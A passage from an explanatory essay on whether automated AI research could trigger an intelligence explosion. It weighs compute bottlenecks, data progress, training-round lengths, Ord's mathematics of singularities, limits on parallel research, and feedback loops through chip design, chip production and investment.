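The near-frontier estimate has a worse problem, which is that it assumes research compute is a third of training compute in every year of the data. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate could be badly wrong. The ratio is also hard to reconcile with the finding that only 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went into final training runs. An error in the ratio would not affect the slope if the true ratio had stayed constant over the years, but nobody has shown that it did.

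### Ways round a shortage of chips

Researchers already predict how large models will perform from much smaller ones. If an experiment with a thousandth of the compute were just as informative, a laboratory could run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu allow for this, but it doesn't change their conditions, because a one-time gain raises the number of experiments only once. For progress to keep accelerating, AI researchers would have to get steadily better at extrapolating from ever smaller experiments.

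Small experiments can also mislead. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 for dividing compute between a bigger model and more data. The rule gave too little to data, partly because it was based on experiments with small models. The error hardly mattered at the sizes Kaplan's team had tested, but it wasted much more compute in larger training runs.

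Forethought replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute. If these experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't. The argument holds only if the measured progress came from research. If much of it came from growth in compute, as Gundlach and colleagues find, progress could have looked steady even as research got harder.

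AI researchers could also get more out of each chip by stopping unpromising runs early, designing better experiments and optimising the code. The savings might be large, but they are limited, because once a laboratory wastes almost no compute, additional researchers can save little more. The remaining ideas also still get harder to find.

Some improvements may need hardly any experimental compute, such as better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. Forethought argues that a company needs only one route to better AI that compute doesn't block, and will choose whichever makes the best use of abundant labour. But that route would also have to allow enough improvement, and nobody knows how much scaffolding can provide. Forethought mentions an extreme case in which AI researchers replace an experiment by doing all its arithmetic in their own reasoning. It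 accepts that this isn't practical. The AI researchers would also run on chips, and would use far more of them than the experiment would.

Forethought has better grounds for doubting that estimates from manufacturing apply to AI research:

- The estimates often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. An intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude.
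- They measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. When a survey asked eight AI researchers what would happen if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one, their median guess was that progress would be six times as fast.
- Over longer periods, estimates of σ tend to be closer to 1, perhaps because firms find new methods that suit the inputs they have. Human firms take years to do this, but fast AI researchers might take days or weeks.

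These are good reasons to distrust the figure of 0.7, but they don't establish a higher one. Forethought thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, mainly because it finds it implausible that unlimited superhuman researchers could speed up progress less than tenfold. It considers the differences within this range minor until labour has grown more than a thousandfold. Its own formula, however, implies that a thousandfold increase in labour makes progress about 10 times as fast if σ is 0.83 and 32 times as fast if σ is 1.

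The formula also treats both inputs alike, so if σ is 0.71, no amount of compute could make a fixed staff more than about six times as fast. Yet compute per researcher has risen enormously, and companies are still eager to buy more. So either labour and raw compute are better substitutes than a σ of 0.71 implies, or raw compute is the wrong thing to count. If researchers need near-frontier experiments, companies have to keep buying chips just to run as many of them as before.

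### Experiments that could settle the question

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Ho and Whitfill, proposes ways to test these claims. One experiment would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets. Another would check whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, compute is less of a bottleneck. A third would train models on controlled combinations of algorithms and data to measure how much of past software progress came from each.

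Ho and Whitfill expect such experiments to improve the evidence but not fully settle the debate, because few organisations could run them at frontier scale. They also suggest studying whether past advances came mostly from laboratories with plenty of compute or from the same few researchers.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper versions. One is a randomised trial that varies the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. Another is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But a doubling may be too small for their answers to be very informative. In Forethought's formula, twice the researchers make progress 33% faster if σ is 0.5 and 46% faster if σ is 2, and few managers could judge such a difference. With ten times the researchers, progress would be 1.8 times as fast if σ is 0.5 and 4.3 times as fast if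 σ is 2.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues have done some of the small-to-large testing. They tried to find out which inventions were responsible for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in the efficiency of algorithms for training language models between 2012 and 2023. They replaced modern components of a small transformer with older ones and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

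Together, all the changes tested, including the move to transformers from an older design called the LSTM, made training only 7.9 times as efficient at this scale. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Including published estimates for better data and other changes outside these tests brings the total to about 76 times.

Most of the missing progress seems to depend on scale. When Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size, the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute. They extrapolated this trend to a typical large training run of 2023, about 10²² operations, and got these gains:

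| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352-fold |
| Correcting Kaplan's rule | 3.7-fold |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold |

Together, the changes make training about 3,360 times as efficient, or nearly 12 doublings. More than ten of those doublings come from the first two changes, whose benefits grow with scale. For a small training run of 10¹⁶ operations, the gain over the same period might be only about 20-fold, less than hardware improved in a decade.

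Algorithmic efficiency can therefore appear to rise even when nobody has invented anything. Suppose a company trains the same kind of modern transformer every year, with more compute each time. Its algorithm appears to improve by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but is always twice as efficient as a plainer transformer. This is one way growing compute makes r look too high.

In the extreme formula from Cunningham and colleagues, C = min(A, T) × T, capability C can't rise above 10,000 while training compute T stays at 100, even if AI researchers raise A to 1,000. Their extra research becomes useful when the company adds training compute. Doubling T to 200 then raises C to 40,000.

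Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies found methods for large training runs because those were the methods they wanted. If so, past progress may be a poor guide to what AI could achieve with limited compute. Companies had little reason to look for algorithms that needed more compute than they could get, and no way to test them. An AI told to improve itself on fixed chips would have more reason to look for better ways to use small training runs, and might find them. Academic laboratories have had to work on that problem for years, though with far fewer researchers than an automated company would have.

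In *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, Forethought points out that algorithms' dependence on scale could make an explosion either less or more likely. Past progress on fixed compute was slower than it looked, so future progress might also be slower than expected. But if each increase in compute makes new algorithms useful, an explosion that starts after several more years of compute growth could draw on many improvements that don't work today. The evidence doesn't favour either possibility, because nobody can count the algorithms that only help at untried scales.

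The exact figures from Gundlach and colleagues are also uncertain. Their largest models had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so their figures for 2023 are long extrapolations. Researchers have spent much less effort on scaling LSTMs than transformers, and better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap between the two. The study stops in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, where models learn from the success or failure of their own attempts. Forethought thinks this method probably depends on scale too, since small models succeed too rarely to learn much, but no one has measured the effect cleanly.

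### How much depends on data

Some of the progress that forecasters credit to algorithms may come from better training data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) compares the language model Qwen3 with the older Llama 2. Their designs are almost identical, but Qwen3 performs far better. Millidge attributes nearly all of the difference to larger datasets that match the tasks people care about and test. Companies pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers, and they build copies of popular websites for models to practise on. Millidge bases his claim on experience in the field and offers no detailed measurements.

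Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran much the same test that Millidge proposed. They trained small models on different combinations of model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ operations. Replacing the oldest data with the newest made training 12 times as efficient, while replacing the oldest design with the newest made it only 3.7 times as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues likewise found only small gains from changes to the transformer after 2017.

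The result may not hold for frontier models. Patel and Han note that carefully selecting training text helps small models most, because they have little capacity to spare, while large models may do better with more, lower-quality text. They scored the models mainly on fairly easy multiple-choice questions. Their measure also misses much of the value of better designs, many of which kept very large training runs from breaking down.

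Ho and Whitfill think an explosion would be less likely if most software progress comes from data. Selecting better text from the internet uses up a limited supply, and Chan and colleagues report that this supply is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Automation might still help. Patel and Han credit Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, with observing that much past work on data looks like something automated researchers could do, such as training models on different selections of text and keeping whichever works best. But these experiments take compute, so a laboratory that automated them would again be limited by its supply of chips.

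In mathematics and coding, models can also learn from their own successful attempts, because a computer can check the answers. Chan and colleagues think AI research suits this approach, because an agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the new model is better. But each check may be an expensive experiment, and a short test can't show whether an idea will work at large scale. In biology, feedback may have to come from slower, noisier or more expensive tests in the physical world.

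Millidge sees the need for so much handmade data as a sign that current systems still lack a core ability to learn, and he now expects general AI somewhat later than he used to. Cunningham and colleagues are more hopeful about the supply of data, because AI systems could help design the environments in which later models practise. That would be easiest in software, where the environment can check the work automatically. A practice environment for drug design would still need laboratory results to show which molecules work.

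## How long each round takes and what shape growth can have

A laboratory with all the chips and data it wants still has to wait for results. The formula behind the condition r > 1 leaves out this wait, because in it AI researchers become more productive the instant A rises. Real laboratories work in rounds, in which they find better methods, train a new model, test it and then put it to work. The length of a round, called the generation time, determines whether progress could become infinite even in theory, and it affects how many months an acceleration would take.

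### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Growth is exponential when every doubling of A takes the same time. If the doubling times shrink toward zero, A eventually overtakes every exponential. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows that even then A need not reach infinity in finite time.

Suppose A rises at a rate f(A) that depends only on its current level. A small gain dA then takes a time of dA ÷ f(A), and adding up all the gains from the starting level A₀ gives

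time to reach infinity = ∫ dA ÷ f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If this integral is finite, A passes every finite level before some fixed date, which mathematicians call a singularity. If the integral is infinite, that date never comes. Three cases show the difference:

- With f(A) = A, growth is exponential. The integral of 1/A is log A, which has no upper limit, so there is no singularity.
- With f(A) = A², the integral from 1 to infinity is exactly 1. A becomes infinite after one unit of time.
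- With f(A) = A log A, the percentage growth rate is log A, which rises forever, so A overtakes every exponential. But the integral is log(log A), which also has no upper limit, though it rises extremely slowly. A never becomes infinite.

In the A log A case, the *number* of doublings grows exponentially. If A has doubled 10 times by some date and 20 times by one year later, it will have doubled 40 times by the year after that.

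The next table compares three laboratories whose first doubling takes a year. In the middle row, the second doubling takes half as long as the first, the third takes a third as long, and so on. This is close to growth at rate A log A. The last row shows the laboratory with a growing AI workforce from the earlier example.

| Growth | First four doublings (months) | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 30 | Time for infinitely many |
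|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years | 30 years | never |
| Close to A log A | 12, 6, 4, 3 | 2.9 years | just under 4 years | never |
| Each doubling 25% shorter | 12, 9, 6.75, 5.1 | 3.8 years | just under 4 years | 4 years |

For the first 30 doublings, a billionfold improvement, the laboratory that never reaches infinity stays ahead of the one that does. A forecast of a singularity is therefore little help in judging how fast progress would be at any level of AI that people need to plan for.

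### Why the usual models miss this case

Most models of the feedback loop use a power law, in which A rises at a rate proportional to A^p. In the Jones model with full automation, p is 1 + λ − β. Ord calls this exponent r, but here r means the returns to research effort, λ/β. Both are above 1 exactly when λ > β, but their sizes usually differ. If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.29, Ord's r is 1.11 and the r used here is about 1.4. The two are easy to confuse because both happen to be 1.39 with the exponents that Chan and colleagues use, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01.

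When p is even slightly above 1, each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the one before, so the doubling times add up to a finite total. Any power law whose doublings get shorter must therefore reach infinity in finite time. Tadepalli finds that in his model the condition for lasting acceleration is also the condition for a singularity, but this follows from the choice of formula. In the middle row of the table, the doublings shorten by 50%, then 33%, then 25%, which no power law can produce.

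Growth at rate A log A is conceivable. Ord supposes that A is the number of AI researchers and that each contributes in proportion to log A, because researchers benefit slightly from one another's work. He admits that few formulas fall between exponential growth and a singularity, and that a little duplicated work could easily rule them out. If AI researchers benefited from every improvement instantly, he would consider these formulas "something of an interesting footnote".

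Suppose some measure of AI grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. A forecaster who fitted a power law to this data would predict that the measure reaches infinity by a particular date. But if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure would stay finite at every date. Whether a singularity occurs depends on how fast AI improves at every level up to infinity, so no finite stretch of data can confirm or rule one out unless we already know the formula for growth. Ord concludes that measured returns above 1 are limited evidence for an explosion.

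Whether growth counts as faster than exponential depends on the scale, since exponential growth in A is a straight line on a scale that measures log A. A singularity appears on both scales, because if A passes every finite level by some date, log A does too. The exception is a scale with a maximum, as with Hutter's chess program. Ord thinks this matters for METR's time horizon, because an infinite horizon would only mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test, and the AI might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

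### Rounds of fixed length and rounds that shrink

Suppose a laboratory completes a round every six months, and every round squares A. Starting from 2, A is 4 after six months, 16 after a year and 65,536 after two years. After five years, or ten rounds, it has 309 digits. With six-month rounds, A is still finite at any date, however large the improvements, because the laboratory has completed a finite number of rounds and each added a finite amount.

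If the first round takes 6 months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into 12 months. A then passes every finite level before the year ends, even if it starts at 2 and each round adds only 1. In that case, A is only 12 after ten rounds, with less than nine hours of the year left.

Ord proves that a model with separate rounds can have a singularity only if the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. Rounds of 6, 3, 2, 1.5 months and so on (six months divided by the round's number) don't shrink fast enough, because their total grows without limit. Gains of 1, ½, ¼ and so on are too small, because they never add up to more than 2. Any minimum round length, even one second, also rules out a singularity.

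Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. In the laboratory that squares A every six months, the first round contains one doubling, the second two and the third four, so the average doubling time falls from 6 months to 3 to 1.5. Round lengths in the other laboratory shrink the same way, but only that laboratory reaches infinity, because each round in the squaring laboratory still takes six months.

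The power-law models reach infinity because they have no rounds. In these models, AI researchers' gains compound continuously, like interest paid at every instant. Compounding daily instead would barely affect ordinary exponential growth, but with faster growth, that change can determine whether the result is finite or infinite. In models whose rounds have a minimum length, growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite goes from a rare exception to what Ord calls "the default".

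### What sets the length of a round

Training is usually the longest step. Chan and colleagues report that training runs can take three months or more, and say there is no direct evidence on how much such slow processes would limit an intelligence explosion. The gap between major models has typically been longer than a training run, at one to two years according to Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), although researchers can work on the next model's methods while the current one trains.

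The length of a training run is partly a choice. Epoch AI found in 2025 that runs for the largest language models had been getting about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and estimated that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile. Instead of training for longer than that, a company would do better to start later with newer methods and chips.

A short calculation reproduces the limit. Suppose a company wants the best possible model by a certain date, and algorithms and chips together improve at a continuous rate g. A run of T years has to start T years before that date, with the methods and chips available then, so its value is proportional to T × e^(−gT). This is highest when T is 1/g. Epoch AI's central estimates are that algorithms improve threefold each year and computing power per dollar improves 1.35-fold. That makes g about 1.4 and the longest worthwhile run 8.6 months.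 If algorithms improved ten times as fast, g would be about 11 and the limit would fall to roughly one month. Faster progress would therefore give companies a reason to shorten their training runs, though a shorter run on the same chips also uses less compute.

Experiments take time too, and many have to happen in order, because researchers need the result of one to design the next. More chips let a laboratory run more of these sequences side by side but don't make any single sequence faster.

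Testing a new model and deciding how to use it may be the hardest steps to speed up if people insist on taking part. If these steps take two weeks and the company can't start the next round until they are done, it can complete at most 26 rounds a year, however fast its AI researchers are. Governments might also impose a minimum time for each round. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much capabilities may increase within a given period, and Ord mentions enforced pauses at certain levels of capability. Ord also suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, which would at least show whether rounds are getting shorter.

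Some loops are already very short, since an AI agent can rewrite its own scaffolding in seconds and run again. Ord doubts that this would lead far by itself, because scaffolding is only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, and the gains would soon run out if the underlying model never changed.

### Shorter training runs, or none

Eth and Davidson give two replies to the objection that training takes too long. The first is that laboratories can improve a model without retraining it from scratch, through better prompts, better scaffolding or short periods of extra training. AI researchers might also find ways to modify parts of an existing model directly. If training became the bottleneck, companies would have a strong incentive to look for such methods. Eth and Davidson accept that these methods might not be enough.

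Their other reply is that more efficient training can also be faster. Suppose a run takes two months and better algorithms make training 30 times as efficient. A company could use the whole gain to train a more capable model, or it could cut the run to 20 days and still train a model with ten times the effective compute. If each run takes 90% as long as the one before, starting with a two-month run, all the runs together take 20 months. If each takes 75% as long, the total is eight months.

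Efficiency gains used to shorten training runs don't make the AI researchers better, so retraining slows the acceleration. Forethought's central guess is that without retraining, software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. With retraining, a company needs a sixth doubling to halve its training time, so the acceleration takes about 20% longer. The extra doubling matters more when the acceleration would otherwise be faster. If one doubling were enough to double the pace, retraining would raise the number to two. The exponents that Chan and colleagues use imply about 2.6 doublings, which retraining would raise to 3.6, an increase of nearly 40%.

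This estimate assumes that training runs have been getting shorter all along. Forethought also made a simple simulation of a laboratory that suddenly automates its research while its training runs are still long. Half the compute goes to finding better algorithms and half to continuously retraining the model. The table shows how many months pass in the simulation before software becomes infinite.

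| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run of 30 days | First training run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long. Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months unless training runs are already much shorter when it begins or improvements that don't require retraining turn out to be large.

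The simulation avoids Ord's objection only because retraining in it is continuous, so there are no separate rounds with a minimum length. Forethought also assumes that a company can always train faster by spreading the work over more chips, and warns that retraining could cause a much longer delay if this isn't possible. Eth and Davidson write that training runs could eventually approach zero duration. Ord expects them to reach some minimum duration, which is easier to believe because some steps in a training run depend on the results of earlier ones.

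### How many researchers can work at once

A larger AI workforce shortens a round only if the researchers can divide up the work. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, contrasts research with ordinary production, where a company that doubles its workers and machines can always double its output by doing the same thing twice. If two research teams discover the same algorithm, they have produced no more than one team would have.

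Like Ho and Whitfill, Trammell objects that a constant λ implies a laboratory could progress at any speed by adding enough researchers. In his example of a factory where robots build robots, no number of today's engineers with today's tools could double productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. With a very accurate simulator of the production line, they could test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology and argues that progress depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the technology that lets them work in parallel.

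The ceiling on useful researchers can rise as technology improves, so what matters is how fast it rises. To see this in the Jones model, take λ = 1 and β = 0.72, values from the earlier table. Each doubling of A then makes research about 65% harder, while the AI workforce doubles. Suppose the laboratory already has more AI researchers than it can use:

- If the ceiling also doubles with every doubling of A, each doubling takes 82% as long as the last, and the explosion goes ahead as before.
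- If the ceiling rises by 80%, each doubling takes 92% as long as the last. Progress still accelerates, but more slowly.
- If the ceiling rises by 65%, the extra researchers only just make up for the harder research. Progress may be much faster than it was with human researchers, but it no longer accelerates.

Trammell describes the same three possibilities in general terms. In his model too, progress on fixed inputs won't explode if r is below 1. If r is above 1, the outcome also depends on how fast the ceiling rises, which hardly anyone has studied. He thinks the ceiling has rarely mattered because researchers were the scarcer input. That would explain why historical estimates of r don't reflect it, but it also means there is little historical evidence that the ceiling is low.

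New copies of an AI researcher start with everything the others know, and they can share code and experimental results without the years of training people need. Trammell expects this to allow one large jump in how many can work together, after which raising that number would again take further research. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects companies will eventually be able to make their AI researchers more varied, perhaps more varied than human teams.

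He also points out that the ceiling applies only to the number of researchers working at once. Progress can still speed up if each one gets better at judging which ideas to pursue.

One could measure the ceiling by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem and the same amount of time, then finding the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. Trammell suggests using the problem of training a small language model more efficiently. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly the ceiling rises. Every group would start from the same place, so the test would also separate the effect of crowding from the effect of ideas getting harder to find.

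### A large acceleration without a singularity

Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects AI to become literally infinite. People who use models with a singularity usually mean that the curve fits until growth reaches some limit that the model leaves out. A minimum generation time is one such limit, and it matters much more for the predicted singularity than for the years before it.

In the calculation where progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months, A has risen about 360-fold by then and would become infinite about two months later if the formula continued to hold. Now suppose the laboratory replaces its AI researchers with better ones only at the end of each round, and nothing else changes.

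| Length of each round | Months until A has risen 360-fold | Months until A is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| No rounds (continuous feedback) | 17 | 19 |
| 1 month | 21 | never |
| 3 months | 27 | never |
| 6 months | 36 | never |

If rounds never get shorter, there is no singularity, but fixed three-month rounds delay the 360-fold improvement by only ten months. These figures depend on the same doubtful exponents as the original calculation, and they leave out compute shortages and the limits on working in parallel. They do show that progress could still accelerate greatly even if infinite growth is impossible.

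Growth can also speed up if the rounds get shorter, even if each one achieves no more than before. Suppose each round improves A by 10%. With two rounds a year, A grows by 21% a year. If AI researchers cut the rounds to a minimum of one week, A grows about 140-fold a year. Ord considers something like this quite plausible. Growth would be exponential while the rounds ran at human speed, faster than exponential while they got shorter, and exponential again once they reached their minimum length, until AI approached some upper limit.

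Even a one-off speed-up could be dangerous, as Ord points out, because a lasting tenfold pace would bring a decade of progress every year.

Long rounds also have a drawback for safety, because each new model differs more from the last. In the example with three-month rounds, the first round raises A 1.4-fold and the ninth raises it 3.5-fold. Ord warns that large jumps between models would leave society no chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems before much more powerful ones replaced them.

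## The slower loops through chips and investment

The loops in the earlier sections ran on a fixed stock of chips. In practice, companies keep buying more, and AI could help increase the supply by designing better chips, helping to build chip factories and power plants, and bringing in the money to pay for them. These loops take much longer than a software improvement, but they could keep progress accelerating even if r for software is below 1. More chips would also ease any shortage of compute for experiments.

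### AI that designs chips

In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the chip technology loop starts when AI takes over the research at companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, and TSMC, which manufactures them. It then runs as follows:

1. AI produces a better chip design or manufacturing process.
2. Factories adapt to it and print a stock of new chips.
3. Data centres install the chips.
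4. The extra compute trains better AI and runs more copies of it, which go back to work on chips.

Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* says that designing a leading-edge chip takes 18 to 36 months. Sequoia has a reason to stress how slow design is now, because it has invested in Ricursive, which wants to speed it up with AI. Forethought estimates that adapting factories and printing the chips takes many more months. Installation is quicker. The cloud company CoreWeave took about three months to install chips in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). At these speeds, a chip design started today would add compute in two years at the earliest. AI could shorten the design stage but would have less effect on manufacturing.

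AI already does some chip design work. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* lists five stages where the company applies it, from laying out components to verifying finished designs. Tom's Hardware reports that a system called ArchAgent took two days to develop a rule for which data a processor should keep in its fast memory. The rule beat the previous best by 5.3% on one set of workloads. On a test that engineers had already worked on extensively, a 0.9% gain took 18 days. One of the system's developers says people still have to give it a lot of guidance.

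Forethought estimates that each doubling of all the inputs to chip research has historically produced about five doublings of computing power per dollar, which would mean an r of about 5. The figure for AI labour alone must be lower, because chip researchers also need laboratories and test equipment, and chips are now closer to their physical limits. Forethought still gives this loop a 65% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself once AI does all the research, compared with 50% for software. It calls these numbers very rough, and they leave out regulation and conflict.

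### Machines that build chips and power plants

In the chip production loop, robots run by AI mine materials, build factories and power plants, and make more chips and robots. Ideas getting harder to find would matter less in this loop, because twice as many robots can build twice as many factories even if nobody invents anything. If the robots also improve, doubling their number more than doubles what they can build. Shortages of raw materials could lower this return, though innovation has more than made up for them in the past. Forethought estimates an 80% chance that this loop could sustain acceleration on its own.

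It is also the slowest loop, because a new chip factory takes years to build. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives a build time of 2.1 years for a data centre that draws a gigawatt, about as much power as a million American homes use. Those times are for human construction crews. Forethought expects AI to automate this work last, because the work involves many kinds of physical task and robotics has advanced relatively slowly.

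### Revenue and investor confidence

The investment loop is already running and doesn't depend on robots. A better model brings in revenue, or money from investors who expect revenue later. The company uses the money to order chips and data centres, then uses the new compute to develop the next model.

Anthropic's expansion shows how long this takes. In November 2025, when its sales were running below $9 billion a year, it announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, and lenders agreed to much of it before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026. About $35 billion is for chips and $15 billion for five data centres. The lenders release the chip money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, and Epoch AI expects them to have paid out $24 billion by summer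 2027, more than a year and a half after the announcement.

Broadcom, a supplier of the chips, agreed to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt, so the lenders were not relying on Anthropic alone. Most of the protected debt pays 5.75% interest, while the unprotected debt pays 8.5%, partly because its holders are also repaid last. By May 2026 Anthropic's sales were running at more than $47 billion a year, which should make the next loans easier to get.

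A company that needs compute quickly can rent existing chips. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre belonging to its rival xAI. Such deals avoid the wait for construction, but they only move compute from one company to another. The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, so some of the extra spending went on higher prices for the same chips.

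### How weak loops can add up

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several research sectors that make each other more productive, and an economy whose output pays for more research. Their main result is that feedback loops too weak to sustain acceleration alone can do so together.

Suppose 10% better software gives a company 10% more AI labour, because the same chips can run more AI researchers, and 10% better chips also give it 10% more. Suppose also that 10% more AI labour eventually makes software another 7% better and chips another 4% better.

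| Gain that follows | From 10% better software | From 10% better chips |
|---|---|---|
| In software | 7% | 7% |
| In chips | 4% | 4% |

If chips never improve, a 10% gain in software leads to further gains of 7%, 4.9%, 3.4% and so on, for a total of about 33% including the original 10%. If software never improves, the gains in chips shrink faster, from 10% to 4% to 1.6%.

When software and chips can both improve, the 10% gain in software leads to further gains of 7% in software and 4% in chips. Together these add about 11% to AI labour, which leads to gains of 7.7% and 4.4%, then 8.5% and 4.8% in the next pass. Each pass multiplies both gains by 1.1, so they grow instead of dying out.

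That multiplier is the table's dominant eigenvalue. With more sectors, one can find it by running a set of gains through the table repeatedly until the proportions between sectors stop changing. From then on, each pass multiplies every gain by the eigenvalue, and progress accelerates if it is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues state the formal condition using a slightly different table, which shows how 1% more of each input changes the amount of every input added per year, but the threshold is also 1.

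Weak loops combine only if progress in one speeds up the other. If better software didn't help chip research and better chips didn't help software research, the multiplier would be 0.7, the larger of the two separate figures, and progress would slow down.

The eigenvalue condition also leaves out delays. If every gain in the example arrived three months after the labour that produced it, the growth rate of AI labour would rise by about 46% a year. If gains in chips took three years instead, it would rise by only about 8% a year. The multiplier is 1.1 in both cases, but only the faster case resembles an explosion.

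In Cunningham and colleagues' model, AI-driven economic growth adds two loops to the software loop. Growth pays for training compute and data in one, and for experiments and AI researchers in the other. The condition for an intelligence explosion is then that the strengths of the three loops add up to more than 1, so strengths of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2 would be enough. The loop through training compute could work even without better algorithms, if more capable AI raised output enough. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* puts the condition more plainly by requiring that each dollar the economy spends on running AI eventually return more than a dollar of output.

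Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. When AI did all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors, growth became infinite within six years. Ord showed that whether growth ever becomes infinite depends heavily on the formula, so the more useful finding is that so little automation outside software was enough. Davidson and colleagues also found that hard-to-automate tasks don't change the result if automation spreads fast enough. Chan and colleagues caution that there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would slow progress.

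Forethought estimates a 50% chance of sustained acceleration from software alone, 75% when chip technology is included, and 90% when chip production is included as well. In one scenario it considers plausible, software and chip design together are too weak to sustain acceleration, which comes only when machines also build the factories. Because of the long delays, progress would start at about its 2020 to 2024 pace and become extremely fast much later.

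### Buying progress sooner

Investment can also speed up progress per year without any help from AI. With a fixed staff, the laboratory described earlier takes 12, 18, 27, 41 and 61 months to complete its first five doublings of efficiency. If it instead triples its researchers and experimental compute every year, the same doublings take about 8.1, 6.3, 5.5, 5.1 and 4.9 months.

Each doubling still takes as much effort as before, so the speed-up lasts only as long as the expansion. If the company stops expanding after the fifth doubling, the next three take 5.9, 8.8 and 13.2 months.

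AI companies have been expanding at about this rate. The table combines figures from Epoch AI, including its *Data Insights*, with the staff growth estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

| Input | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5-fold | since 2020 |
| Cost of training them | 3.5-fold | recent trend |
| OpenAI's total compute | about 4-fold | 2024 and 2025 |
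| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4-fold | 2023 to 2026 |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3-fold | recent trend |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold | 2.5-fold | since 2024 |
| Staff at leading AI companies | 2- to 3-fold | 2023 to 2025 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49-fold | since 2023 |

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

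Multiplying the growth in training costs by the growth in performance per dollar gives 5.2, close to the measured 5-fold growth in training compute. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of that growth comes from higher spending and one quarter from better performance per dollar. AI's contribution to chip design so far can account for only part of that quarter.

### Whether spending can outgrow the economy

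The main objection to the investment loop is that no industry can grow faster than the economy for long. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that worldwide investment in AI chips and data centres would approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) puts US investment in AI infrastructure at about 0.8% of the country's output in early 2026.

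The leading companies can postpone the problem by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total.

To keep quadrupling compute every year from then on, the world would have to increase spending about 2.7-fold a year, even if chip performance per dollar kept rising 49% a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth of the world's current output. Epoch AI concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

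There is little sign yet that AI is raising productivity. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a research note from the US Federal Reserve, compares industries with high, medium and low exposure to AI. Productivity has grown faster in the more exposed industries, but these trends have changed little. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, far too little to pay for spending that nearly triples every year. Soto and colleagues point out that earlier technologies of this kind raised productivity only years after the investment, so the weak effect to date doesn't rule out a large one later.

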